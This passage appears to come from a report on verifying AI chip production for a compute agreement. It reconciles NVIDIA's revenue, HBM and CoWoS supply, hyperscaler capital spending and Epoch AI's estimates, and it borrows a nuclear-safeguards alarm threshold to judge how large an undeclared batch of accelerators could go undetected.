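Suppose a memory maker sells a chip designer 100 million gigabytes of HBM at $15 per gigabyte in one year and 110 million at $22.50 in the next. Its HBM revenue rises from $1.5 billion to $2.475 billion. An analyst who still used the $15 price would calculate that it had sold 165 million gigabytes in the second year. At 288 gigabytes per accelerator, and ignoring packaging losses, that is enough for 573,000 accelerators. The 110 million gigabytes actually sold are enough for only 382,000, so the analyst would wrongly suspect the designer of hiding a third of its accelerators.

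The same mistake could hide some of the accelerators a dishonest designer had not declared. If the analyst expected prices to rise by half and they rose by only a quarter, the analyst would underestimate how many gigabytes the seller's revenue represented. Memory makers have traditionally told investors how much their DRAM shipments, measured in bits, changed from the previous quarter. This helps separate volume from price for DRAM as a whole, but not for HBM.

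A designer could also hide accelerators by overstating its packaging losses. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of CoWoS-S packages work, and a lower share of Blackwell's CoWoS-L packages. A designer that started 1 million packages at a 99% yield would get 990,000 working accelerators. If it claimed a yield of 95%, it could declare 950,000 and hide 40,000. Its HBM purchases would match the false declaration exactly. The inspector would have to check the packaging plant's test records or count the 50,000 failed packages that the designer claimed to have.

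Stocks of HBM create a mismatch that should be temporary, because a memory maker records a sale when it delivers the stacks, but the designer may keep them for months before packaging. If accelerators' share of inventory was at the middle of Epoch AI's range, NVIDIA's raw materials in January 2026 probably included $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion of HBM for accelerators. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA acquired 70% of this stock in the last quarter of 2025. That assumption alone assigns roughly $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion of demand to a quarter whose residual was only about $0.3 billion.

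The amount of memory in each accelerator can also change. SK Hynix told investors that some customers were considering stacks with eight layers of memory instead of 12 so that they could build more accelerators from a limited supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026). If each layer held the same amount, the same number of gigabytes would fill 50% more stacks. SK Hynix expects higher-capacity layers to offset much of the reduction in each stack. An inspector would therefore do better to ask for the number of stacks delivered, by type, than for total gigabytes, because the number of stacks each accelerator model needs is part of its physical design and easy to check.

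### Long-term contracts

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* described the entire rise in NVIDIA's commitments in the July 2026 quarter as memory, including a supply pact with SK Hynix. NVIDIA attributed the rise only "primarily" to memory, so it is safer to treat $160 billion as an upper limit on memory commitments. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, inferred that the commitments came mainly from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, but NVIDIA does not name the suppliers in its figures.

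The further increase by October may include more than memory. NVIDIA's November announcement also covered wafers, packaging, assembly and substrates, the small boards on which chip packages sit. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to increase its capacity dedicated to NVIDIA to more than 3.5 times the current level, but production under the agreement is not expected to begin until the second half of 2027. Such a commitment could add to NVIDIA's total long before any accelerators are made with the substrates.

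SK Hynix's statements about its contracts fit this account, but they describe a different quantity.

| | NVIDIA's commitments | SK Hynix's long-term contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Reported size | $279 billion in July 2026 | More than half of production capacity for 2027 and 2028 |
| Other parties | Unnamed suppliers | 14 customers, including large cloud companies |
| Products | Memory and other supplies | Memory, with no published split between HBM and other types |
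| Duration | Payments listed by financial year, mostly through fiscal 2029 | Usually five years |
| Price | Included in the dollar total | Follows the market within a range agreed with each customer |

SK Hynix's contracts are large enough to include everything NVIDIA might have ordered from it. At the third quarter's rate of revenue, half of SK Hynix's output for two years would be worth about $315 billion. NVIDIA's July commitments to all its suppliers for fiscal 2028 and 2029, nearly the same two years, were $175 billion. The comparison therefore shows that NVIDIA's commitments are plausible, but it is too coarse to detect an extra $10 billion of undeclared HBM orders.

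The agreed price ranges make even a single contract hard to match. Suppose NVIDIA agrees to buy 10 million stacks at the market price, within a range of $500 to $700 each. NVIDIA might record a commitment of $5 billion, at the lowest price, while the seller might expect revenue of $7 billion, at the highest. If the market price rose later, NVIDIA's reported commitment could grow without any new order.

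Accounting rules generally require sellers to disclose how much revenue they still expect from firm contracts that last more than a year. This total is a possible counterpart to the buyer's commitments, but sellers don't have to identify the customers, and they can leave out amounts that depend on future prices. The total may also exclude a long-term agreement under which the customer isn't bound to buy until it places each order.

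Customer deposits are easier to match because both sides record a payment that has already been made. SK Hynix's contracts require deposits or similar guarantees so that customers make their planned purchases. The seller normally records the buyer's prepayment as a contract liability, or under other liabilities if it may have to return the money.

Past prepayments suggest that these amounts could be large. NVIDIA had prepaid $3.5 billion under supply and capacity agreements in October 2025, when its supply commitments were $50.3 billion, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unofficial summary of its quarterly report. At the same ratio, about 7%, its $279 billion in commitments would come with about $19 billion in prepayments. An increase to that level should be visible in its accounts.

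NVIDIA's prepayments would be hard to identify in a memory maker's cash balance. SK Hynix's cash rose by 26.5 trillion won ($20 billion) in the third quarter, 杨 reported, but its operating profit was more than three times as large and could explain the whole increase. Liabilities are more useful for this check. The three memory makers' combined liabilities for customer deposits should be at least as large as NVIDIA's prepayments to them. It would be normal for the total to be larger, since other customers also pay deposits, but a shortfall would require an explanation.

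Public accounts therefore lack the detail to match NVIDIA's memory commitments to the memory makers' contracts. An inspector could match them with a list of deposits and deliveries by customer, in HBM stacks as well as dollars.

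## Comparing accelerator sales with cloud companies' capital spending

The last sale in the chain is to the company that will own the accelerators, and that company records the purchase as capital spending. NVIDIA divides its data center revenue between hyperscalers and a group of AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, so an analyst can compare its revenue from hyperscalers with the capital spending they report.

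| Quarter ended | Hyperscale | AI clouds, industrial and enterprise | Data center total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 27, 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | $41.1 billion |
| October 26, 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | $51.2 billion |
| April 26, 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | $75.2 billion |
| July 26, 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | $89.0 billion |
| October 25, 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | $107.6 billion |

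Nvidia published the figures for both July quarters and the April quarter. The October 2026 figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The October 2025 row was calculated from the growth rates in that summary.

### What the hyperscalers spend

Buyers' spending is easiest to compare with chip shipments in the autumn of 2025, because NVIDIA's disclosed shipment totals also run to October 2025. The table gives the capital spending that each company reported to investors. Oracle's figure covers September to November because it uses a different financial calendar.

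| Company | Capital spending | What the figure includes | Published split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $34.9 billion | New finance leases of $11.1 billion | About half on short-lived assets, mainly processors and accelerators |
| Amazon | $34.2 billion | Cash spending, including warehouses and delivery | None for the quarter |
| Google | $24.0 billion | Cash spending | About 60% of technical infrastructure spending on servers |
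| Meta | $19.4 billion | Cash spending and repayments on finance leases | None for the quarter |
| Oracle | $12.0 billion | Cash spending | Mostly equipment, because Oracle leases its buildings |
| Total | $124.5 billion | | |

NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue was 28% of that total, and the share was probably somewhat higher a year later. In February 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion over the year, Google $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, or a combined $123 billion to $130 billion a quarter. Adding Microsoft and Oracle at their late-2025 quarterly rates of $37.5 billion and $12.0 billion brings the quarterly total to between $172 billion and $180 billion. NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue of $60.1 billion in the quarter ending October 2026 was about a third of that. The true share was probably lower, since the companies' spending was rising during the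 year.

Neither ratio can be used to check NVIDIA's accounts, because nobody outside these companies knows what the ratio should be. A company's capital spending gives only a loose upper limit on how many accelerators it bought.

### Buildings, other equipment and in-house chips

Much of the cloud companies' capital spending goes to land, buildings and power equipment. Excluding half of Microsoft's spending and 40% of Google's lowers the ceiling from $124.5 billion to about $97 billion. However, the companies define these categories differently. Microsoft's short-lived assets include ordinary server processors, and Google puts networking equipment in the same 40% as its data centers, so removing that 40% also removes some equipment that NVIDIA may have sold.

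For Amazon and Meta, the analyst has to use the notes on property. Meta's quarterly accounts list servers and network assets separately from buildings. Amazon's annual accounts separate equipment from land and buildings, but the equipment includes warehouse machinery. The change in either balance between two dates also differs from purchases, because each company removes servers when it retires them and adds new ones only when they enter service.

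A company usually records a server that is waiting for a building or a power connection as construction in progress, along with half-built data centers. The server already counts toward capital spending, but the company has not started to depreciate it, so an estimate of the number of chips based on depreciation would miss it. An inspector should ask for a count of uninstalled servers, since an agreement would presumably cover an accelerator whether or not anyone had switched it on.

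The remaining equipment spending also covers storage, ordinary servers, AMD accelerators and the hyperscalers' in-house chips. Broadcom's forecast for spring 2026 implied that Google was spending about $5.5 billion a quarter on its own accelerators. If Google moved $1 billion from NVIDIA's accelerators to its own, its capital spending would stay the same, but NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue would fall. The same $1 billion might buy a different number of chips, because Google pays Broadcom's margin instead of NVIDIA's.

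### Leases

A company can use accelerators without buying them, so the value of the accelerators it uses can exceed its capital spending. How much of a lease counts as capital spending depends on the type of lease and on how the company defines the term.

In a finance lease, the customer takes on most of the benefits and risks of ownership, so accounting rules treat it much like a purchase made with borrowed money. Hyperscalers count these leases differently in their capital spending, so they could report very different figures for identical servers. If a hyperscaler took $10 billion of servers on a five-year finance lease, Microsoft's measure would include the full $10 billion in the quarter when the lease began. Meta's would include only the repayments, or about $0.5 billion a quarter if they were equal. Amazon's and Google's cash figures would include none of it.

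An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, and none of the five companies counts it as capital spending. The owner of the leased asset records the spending instead. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had committed $248 billion to leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. Meta moved its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a joint venture in October 2025. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the site.

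Leasing buildings and leasing accelerators have opposite effects on the comparison. When a hyperscaler leases its buildings, a larger share of its capital spending goes to equipment, so that spending becomes a tighter ceiling on its accelerator purchases. When it leases the accelerators, they move to another company's accounts and the ceiling no longer covers them. An analyst with only a total for lease commitments cannot tell how much is for each.

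Several companies can have a financial role in one data center site. The developer SB Energy owns a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years to run NVIDIA equipment, and NVIDIA has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the obligations. SB Energy will record the cost of the land and buildings, but these arrangements don't determine which company will record the accelerators as its own.

### Payment terms

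Capital spending measured in cash also depends on when the buyer pays. Bills that NVIDIA's customers have not yet paid go into its accounts receivable, which analysts express as days of sales outstanding:

days of sales outstanding = accounts receivable ÷ quarterly revenue × days in the quarter

Nvidia's days sales outstanding rose from 45 to 60 in the July 2026 quarter, and its receivables reached $63.1 billion. Nvidia attributed the rise to longer payment terms on large, multi-quarter agreements with certain investment-grade customers. The starting figure of 45 days was unusually low. Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary* reported 53 days for the October 2025 quarter and 54 for the quarter before that.

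The receivables show how much customers paid:

cash received = opening receivables + revenue − closing receivables

NVIDIA's receivables in April 2026 were about $40.4 billion, or 45 days of sales. Customers therefore paid about $73.5 billion in the next quarter, while NVIDIA recorded $96.2 billion of sales. Sales growth would have produced $7.2 billion of the $22.7 billion difference even if receivables had stayed at 45 days of sales. The other $15.5 billion came from slower payment.

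If hyperscalers that report cash spending owed all of that $15.5 billion, their reported spending for the period would omit equipment they already had, equal to almost a third of NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue. Payments continued to lag sales in the next quarter, when receivables reached $81 billion, or about 64 days of sales, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026). This implies that customers paid $97.9 billion against sales of $115.8 billion.

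An analyst can correct the buyer's figure if the buyer discloses enough. American companies report property they have received but not paid for in a supplement to the cash flow statement, which leads to this estimate:

equipment and buildings received = cash paid + new finance leases + increase in unpaid bills − increase in deposits

Deposits must be subtracted from cash capital spending because it often includes payments for equipment that has not arrived. Microsoft's figures for the autumn of 2025 show how large the adjustments to cash spending can be. Microsoft reported $34.9 billion of capital spending. It paid $19.4 billion in cash for property and equipment and began $11.1 billion of finance leases. Most of the remaining $4.4 billion was probably property it had received but not yet paid for. The cash figure alone leaves out 44% of the total.

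This correction still fails if the company that owes NVIDIA is not the hyperscaler. A server builder with a good credit rating could get longer payment terms from NVIDIA while the hyperscaler pays the builder on delivery. NVIDIA's receivables would then rise without any delay in the hyperscaler's cash spending.

### Who NVIDIA's direct customers are

NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, such as contract manufacturers, server builders and distributors, from indirect customers, who buy its chips through them. A hyperscaler is often an indirect customer, although it may choose the design, negotiate the price and decide where the servers go.

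Three unnamed direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of NVIDIA's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, about $78 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. Matching them with the three largest hyperscalers would be a mistake, because a contract manufacturer may build for several cloud companies and a cloud company may use several manufacturers.

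To report hyperscale revenue, NVIDIA therefore has to work out who will receive the chips it sold to manufacturers. It estimates sales to these indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. The $60.1 billion of hyperscale revenue in the October 2026 quarter thus depends partly on NVIDIA's judgment, while the total revenue of $115.8 billion is based on its invoices. If a server builder redirected a shipment after NVIDIA had assigned it to a hyperscaler, the split between hyperscale and other revenue would be wrong even though the total was correct.

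The manufacturer's own revenue depends on how it obtains the accelerators. If it buys them from NVIDIA and sells a complete server, its revenue includes the price of the accelerators. If the hyperscaler buys them and sends them to the factory for assembly, the manufacturer records only its fee and the price of any parts it supplied. Switching from the first arrangement to the second could halve the revenue of a server business such as Hon Hai's without changing the number of servers it makes. An analyst therefore needs to know who owned the accelerators before converting a manufacturer's monthly revenue into units.

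Sales by country are also a poor guide. In 2025 NVIDIA switched from classifying sales by the customer's billing address to classifying them by the country of the customer's headquarters. Singapore then disappeared from the breakdown despite NVIDIA's large business there, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Neither method shows where the chips are, which matters for finding smuggled ones. In November 2026 the SEC was investigating NVIDIA's accounting. The inquiry was at an early stage, its focus was not public, and it could end without charges.

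### Chips that hyperscalers rent from AI clouds

Hyperscalers also rent accelerators from AI clouds, and Nvidia counts the sale of those accelerators in its non-hyperscale customer group. Nvidia said hyperscalers' use of AI clouds was one reason that group's revenue grew 25% in the July 2026 quarter, almost twice as fast as hyperscale revenue.

An invented example follows one accelerator, with its share of the server around it.

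| Company | What it does | Revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Sells the accelerator to a contract manufacturer | $40,000 | None |
| Contract manufacturer | Sells the finished server to an AI cloud | $50,000 | None |
| AI cloud | Rents the server to a hyperscaler for four years | $70,000 | $50,000 |
| Hyperscaler | Rents it on to an AI developer | $85,000 | None, if it treats the rent as a running cost |

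The four companies record $245,000 of revenue from a $40,000 accelerator, so adding up "AI revenue" across the industry would count it four times. Capital spending is less prone to double counting because only the AI cloud has bought the server. But the server could still be counted twice if the contract gave the hyperscaler enough control of particular machines to count as a finance lease. A hyperscaler that reports as Microsoft does would then include the server in its own capital spending, and the AI cloud might still have reported the original purchase.

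The sensible rule for an agreement would be to count each accelerator under its owner and record the renter separately. The comparison then has to include spending by AI clouds, some of which are private and publish no accounts. Estrada (2026) reported that NVIDIA's finance chief described customers other than hyperscalers as about half of the data center business. The published share was 45%, or $40.3 billion, in the July 2026 quarter, and an analyst who looked only at hyperscalers' spending would have nothing to compare it with.

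NVIDIA is also a customer of AI clouds. At the end of July it had committed $29 billion to cloud services, which it uses for research and development. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's cloud business mostly runs on equipment that NVIDIA sold and then rented back. The accelerators it rents back count toward both NVIDIA's revenue and the AI cloud's capital spending, even though NVIDIA is the one using them.

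Some newer contracts also allow NVIDIA's revenue to rise without new chip deliveries. Under its agreements with leading AI clouds, NVIDIA earns revenue when it sells the equipment and may later receive part of what the cloud earns from renting it out. An inspector would need NVIDIA to report this later income separately to avoid mistaking growth in rentals for growth in production.

### The customer that changed groups

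In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia moved one company from the AI cloud group to the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed. It revised the earlier quarters to match and did not name the company.

Comparing hyperscale figures from before and after the revision can distort growth. If the company had bought $5 billion of equipment in the April quarter, for example, NVIDIA's original hyperscale figure for that quarter would have been $38.1 billion, not the revised $43.1 billion. Growth to July's $48.7 billion would then have appeared to be 28% instead of 13%. The revision did not change the data center total, so that total is the better series for measuring production.

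The buyers' side has no such correction. NVIDIA doesn't list the members of its hyperscale group, so an analyst who adds up the spending of five well-known companies may leave out the one that moved. Some of NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue would then have no matching spending in the total, but the analyst probably wouldn't notice because the ceiling is so loose.

### Converting revenue into accelerators

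Epoch AI converts NVIDIA's revenue into accelerators in its estimates of chip sales, which are separate from its estimates of components. Its method amounts to:

accelerators = data center revenue × compute share × hardware share ÷ revenue per accelerator

The compute share, which was 80% to 85% of NVIDIA's data center revenue in recent years, excludes networking equipment such as cables and switches. The hardware share, which Epoch AI puts at 95% to 99%, excludes software and cloud services. The revenue left after both exclusions is divided among the chip models on sale, mostly based on NVIDIA's comments to investors.

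Prices are the weakest part of this comparison because NVIDIA doesn't publish them. For the GB200, a version of Blackwell that NVIDIA sells mainly in racks of 72, SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 million to $3.5 million a rack, or $44,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000. Both estimates include networking and payments to server builders for parts that NVIDIA doesn't make. Epoch AI estimated $33,000 to $42,000 of NVIDIA compute revenue per accelerator.

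The estimated price of the newer GB300 is 10% to 20% higher than its predecessor's, at $38,000 to $49,000, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At $15 a gigabyte, the extra memory costs $1,500, which would add $6,000 to the price if NVIDIA earns its usual 75% margin.

### Checking the method against disclosed shipments

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, gave totals for accelerators shipped through October 2025, excluding China. These totals are the best available test of the method.

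| Generation | Disclosed by NVIDIA | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4 million | 4.3 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 7 million | 6.84 million | 2% too low |

The figures in the bottom row match closely because two larger errors cancel. One explanation for these errors is that the model assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, although Epoch AI considers NVIDIA's comments on the split fairly specific. The model's Blackwell prices could also be too high, or NVIDIA may have sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes.

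The model's Blackwell revenue, divided among 3 million accelerators, would come to about $33,000 each, which is at the bottom of the GB200 range and well below the GB300 range. A separate estimate from Epoch AI supports the lower price. It put the production cost of a B200, the accelerator in a GB200, at about $6,400, which would imply a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75% to 80%.

Huang said that the 4 million Hopper accelerators had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but the revenue model assigns about $126 billion to Hopper, which would be about 5 million accelerators at that price. Rounding explains some of the difference, and sales of server parts and lesser chips may explain more.

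"GPU", the usual name for NVIDIA's accelerators, can mean either a package or one of the processors inside it. Huang's figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs counted the two processors in each package separately. A company could double or halve its declaration without lying by changing what it counts. An agreement would have to specify whether to count packages or processors, and use the same unit at the foundry, the packaging plant and the data center.

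### One quarter from spending to chips

For the quarter that ended in October 2025, calculating from the five companies' spending gives two very different limits on the number of accelerators.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Five companies | $124.5 billion |
| Ceiling on equipment | Less half of Microsoft's spending and 40% of Google's | $97 billion |
| NVIDIA's hyperscale revenue | Data center total less the other group | $35.1 billion |
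| Compute revenue | 84.5%, the average for the first three quarters of fiscal 2026 | $29.7 billion |
| Hardware revenue | 95% to 99% | $28.2 billion to $29.4 billion |
| GB300s | Two-thirds of hardware revenue, at $38,000 to $49,000 | 380,000 to 520,000 |
| GB200s | One-third of hardware revenue, at $33,000 to $42,000 | 220,000 to 300,000 |
| Accelerators sold to hyperscalers | | 610,000 to 810,000 |

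The calculation assumes that hyperscalers bought the same proportion of networking equipment as other customers and that all the accelerators were Blackwells. The middle of the price ranges gives about 700,000 accelerators. Adjusting for the shortfall in the Blackwell test raises this to about 830,000, slightly above the top of the unadjusted range, so the published figures are compatible with about 610,000 to 830,000.

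The spending figures are consistent with far more accelerators. If the five companies had spent the whole $97 billion on accelerators at about $36,000 each, they would have bought 2.7 million. They obviously did not, but no published figures break down the other $62 billion, which covers equipment and buildings that were not reported separately. If NVIDIA had left 5% of its hyperscale sales out of its accounts, the missing $1.8 billion would have been less than 3% of that remainder.

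### Chip counts for 2026

The July 2026 quarter is fairly easy to convert, because Blackwell still provided the vast majority of NVIDIA's revenue and the GB300 drove its growth. NVIDIA's new customer groups do not separate compute from networking, so the estimate has to use the older range of 80% to 85%.

| Quarter ended | Revenue converted | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 2026 | Hyperscale, $48.7 billion | 760,000 to 1.08 million |
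| July 26, 2026 | All data center, $89.0 billion | 1.4 million to 2.0 million |
| October 25, 2026 | All data center, $107.6 billion | 1.5 million to 2.4 million |

The range widens in October because $20 billion of revenue came from Vera Rubin, as Shilov reported, and Rubin has no tested price. At the GB300's revenue per accelerator, $20 billion could represent as many as 440,000 Rubins. Nvidia's plans for its Ohio campus suggest far fewer. They equate about 1.5 million GPUs with $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, or $100,000 to $133,000 each. At the higher price, $20 billion would buy only 150,000. The Ohio figure is a poor guide to current prices, since it includes all of Nvidia's equipment at the site and the first buildings aren't expected to open until fiscal 2029. Because new products have no price history, estimates of unit sales are least certain around a product launch, when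 output is changing fastest.

Announced orders offer another check. Amazon has said it will take an additional 2 million NVIDIA GPUs. At the GB300's price, they would cost $76 billion to $98 billion before networking. At July's rate, NVIDIA would take roughly two to three quarters to sell that many GPUs to all hyperscalers combined. If Amazon received them evenly over two years, it would take 250,000 a quarter, or 23% to 33% of July's hyperscale total, which is plausible for one of the largest buyers. To deliver them all within six months, NVIDIA would have to send Amazon nearly everything it was selling to hyperscalers or expand production sharply.

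An inspector could not confirm either schedule from Amazon's accounts, because the company's quarterly capital spending figure combines spending on NVIDIA's accelerators, Amazon's own accelerators, and warehouses. To trace the order, the inspector would need records of NVIDIA's shipments to whichever manufacturers build Amazon's servers, the accelerators' serial numbers, and records of their arrival at each data center.

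## Combining the comparisons and measuring the total slack

A chip designer that hides accelerators needs extra processors, HBM and CoWoS packaging, so an analyst can check whether suppliers produced more than the known buyers used. This is a tighter test than looking at cloud companies' spending, because only a few companies supply these components.

### What the residual contains

The HBM comparison left a residual, and the same formula works for every component:

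residual = total supply − sum of known buyers' estimated demand

Epoch AI has made the fullest public attempt at this calculation, and it labels the residual "Other". Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists partners' stocks, errors in the estimates, unused capacity, and supply to companies Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Apple and Qualcomm for wafers, or Meta, Tesla and Huawei for accelerators. Undeclared accelerators would also fall under "Other", and an analyst could find them only by first estimating everything else in that category.

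"Supply" also means something different for each component. Epoch AI counts the HBM that memory makers sold, but for CoWoS it counts what TSMC's packaging lines could have processed, so idle lines enlarge the residual. Spare lines may also be the wrong kind for Blackwell, which needs CoWoS-L. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-L remained scarce in mid-2025, while CoWoS-S, the older version, had some slack.

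### Epoch AI's component model

The model covers 2024 and 2025. On the demand side, Epoch AI starts with its estimates of accelerator sales, moves them back to the quarter of production, and adds unsold and written-down chips. It then converts accelerators into components. For processors and packaging, the formulas are:

processor wafers = accelerators ÷ (processors per wafer × share that work × packaging yield)

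CoWoS wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

If each accelerator contains one processor, a wafer holds 60 processors, 70% of them work and 95% of the working ones survive packaging, then 1 million accelerators need about 25,000 processor wafers. If only 60% work, they need about 29,000. Epoch AI puts typical processor yields at 50% to 85%, with larger processors at the lower end.

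On the supply side, the wafer total comes from TSMC's revenue and the HBM total from market estimates. For CoWoS, Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for year-end capacity, which were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month for 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 for 2025, and assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints of these ranges give about 645,000 wafers for 2025, the low ends give 600,000, and the high ends give 690,000.

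Epoch AI runs its Monte Carlo simulation 10,000 times with different random values for the uncertain inputs. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

| Component, 2025 | Supply | Four designers' share | NVIDIA's share | Residual | Chance that estimated demand exceeds supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3.83 million | 10% | 7.4% | 3.4 million | Not published |
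| CoWoS | 645,000 wafers | 87% | 58.5% | 84,000 wafers | About 0% |
| HBM | $35 billion | 90% | 69.3% | $3.5 billion | About 5% |

The last column gives the share of simulated results that are impossible, not the chance that someone is hiding chips. Because that share is only 5% for HBM, Epoch AI concludes that some HBM probably went to uses outside its estimates, though the simulation can't identify those uses.

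The results also depend on the version of the model. In an earlier version, Epoch AI found that the four designers used about 12% of advanced wafers and more than 90% of CoWoS. It assumed at the time that foundries made processors 16 weeks before sale (now ten) and that half of NVIDIA's unfinished accelerators had reached packaging (now 70%).

### Why the choice of component matters

An error in the supply estimate matters more when the designer uses only a small share of that supply:

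error as a share of the designer's use = error in total supply ÷ designer's share of supply

A 1% error in the total of 3.83 million advanced wafers is 38,000 wafers, about one-seventh of what NVIDIA's accelerators used, and a 5% error would equal two-thirds of what they used. A 5% error in the HBM market is $1.75 billion, only about 7% of NVIDIA's HBM use.

Errors of that size are likely for wafers. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced wafer capacity at 85% to 95%. That uncertainty alone means the total could be anywhere from 3.6 million to 4.1 million wafers, a gap larger than the four designers' entire use. The wafer comparison is therefore almost useless for finding hidden accelerators, although it should improve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) predicts that AI chips will take a larger share of advanced wafers as designs such as NVIDIA's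 Rubin move to the 3-nanometer process. If NVIDIA's share reached 20%, a 1% error in the total would equal 5% of its use.

### Outside checks and the Trainium2 error

Epoch AI compared its CoWoS estimates with those of the bank JP Morgan and the research firm Global Semi Research.

| CoWoS wafers | Epoch AI | Outside estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | 3% higher |
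| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | 8% lower |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | 5% lower |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) | 1% lower |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) | 37% higher |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) | 19% higher |

The agreement on NVIDIA and AMD is encouraging. Epoch AI suggests that customers other than Google explain the higher Broadcom figures. If so, those customers' use would have fallen from 19,000 wafers to 15,000 in a year when CoWoS capacity roughly doubled. That is possible, but at least one of the estimates is probably wrong as well.

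The error in the estimate for Amazon was much larger. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 accelerators by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 million to 3 million. Epoch AI knew of about 1.3 million in two large data center campuses and inferred that these were about half of the total. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI lowered the estimate in March 2026 to about 1.4 million, well below the plausible range, based on Amazon's own disclosures.

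An estimate based on components had come much closer. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used CoWoS allocations to predict that Amazon would produce 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2s that year. This looked too low to You and colleagues. Epoch AI's revised figures for the four quarters of 2025 add up to 1.09 million.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking sales estimates as one of the model's purposes, but the model's annual totals would probably not have revealed this mistake. The old estimate for 2025 was about 2 million Trainium2s. At the revised model's rate of use, the extra 900,000 chips would have needed about 40,000 CoWoS wafers and $1.8 billion of HBM. Each amount is about half of the corresponding residual, so neither comparison would have shown demand exceeding supply.

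### A test from nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have a formal way to decide whether a gap is too large to ignore. The IAEA, the international agency that inspects nuclear plants, calculates material unaccounted for, or MUF, for each part of a plant:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In an area that holds only countable items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. In an area that processes powder or liquid, inspectors expect some difference because no measurement is exact. They therefore compare MUF with its standard error, σ, which is the typical size of the gap that measurement errors produce. As Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain, the accounting system raises an alarm when:

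MUF > k × σ, with k between 2 and 3

If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant that reports honestly would set off a false alarm about once in 44 checks at k = 2 and once in 740 at k = 3.

Finished accelerators can be counted, so a warehouse count should match the records exactly. Company accounts are more like the powder, because an analyst has to estimate the number of chips from prices and yields. For HBM, the simulation gives a rough value for σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 5% chance of falling below zero puts the $3.5 billion residual 1.645 standard errors above zero, so one standard error is about $2.1 billion, or 6% of the market. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant.

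At k = 2, the alarm would sound when the residual exceeded the honest uses of the leftover HBM by $4.3 billion, or about 18% of NVIDIA's HBM use. An omission of exactly that size would set off the alarm only half the time. The chance of detection would reach 95% if NVIDIA hid accelerators containing $7.8 billion of HBM, nearly a third of its use. The analyst would also need to know how much HBM the untracked buyers took, which nobody has published.

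The true standard error may be larger than the simulated one. Burr and colleagues use the term "dark uncertainty" for cases in which real measurements disagree more than calculations from known sources of error predict. For drums of uranium oxide, such calculations predicted random errors of up to about 1%, but comparisons of measurements found 2% to 4%. The Trainium2 estimate failed in a similar way.

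### Why single quarters are fragile

The four designers accounted for an estimated 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 83% in the second, which left almost no room for error in the first quarter. The capacity estimate assumes steady growth, with monthly capacity rising by about 2,700 wafers each month throughout the year. If that growth had started a month late, first-quarter capacity would have been about 8,000 wafers lower, and estimated demand would have exceeded it by about 5%. If TSMC had then caught up, annual capacity would have been little more than 1% lower.

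HBM has the same problem in the fourth quarter, but moving some of NVIDIA's year-end stock to the third quarter would not change the annual total.

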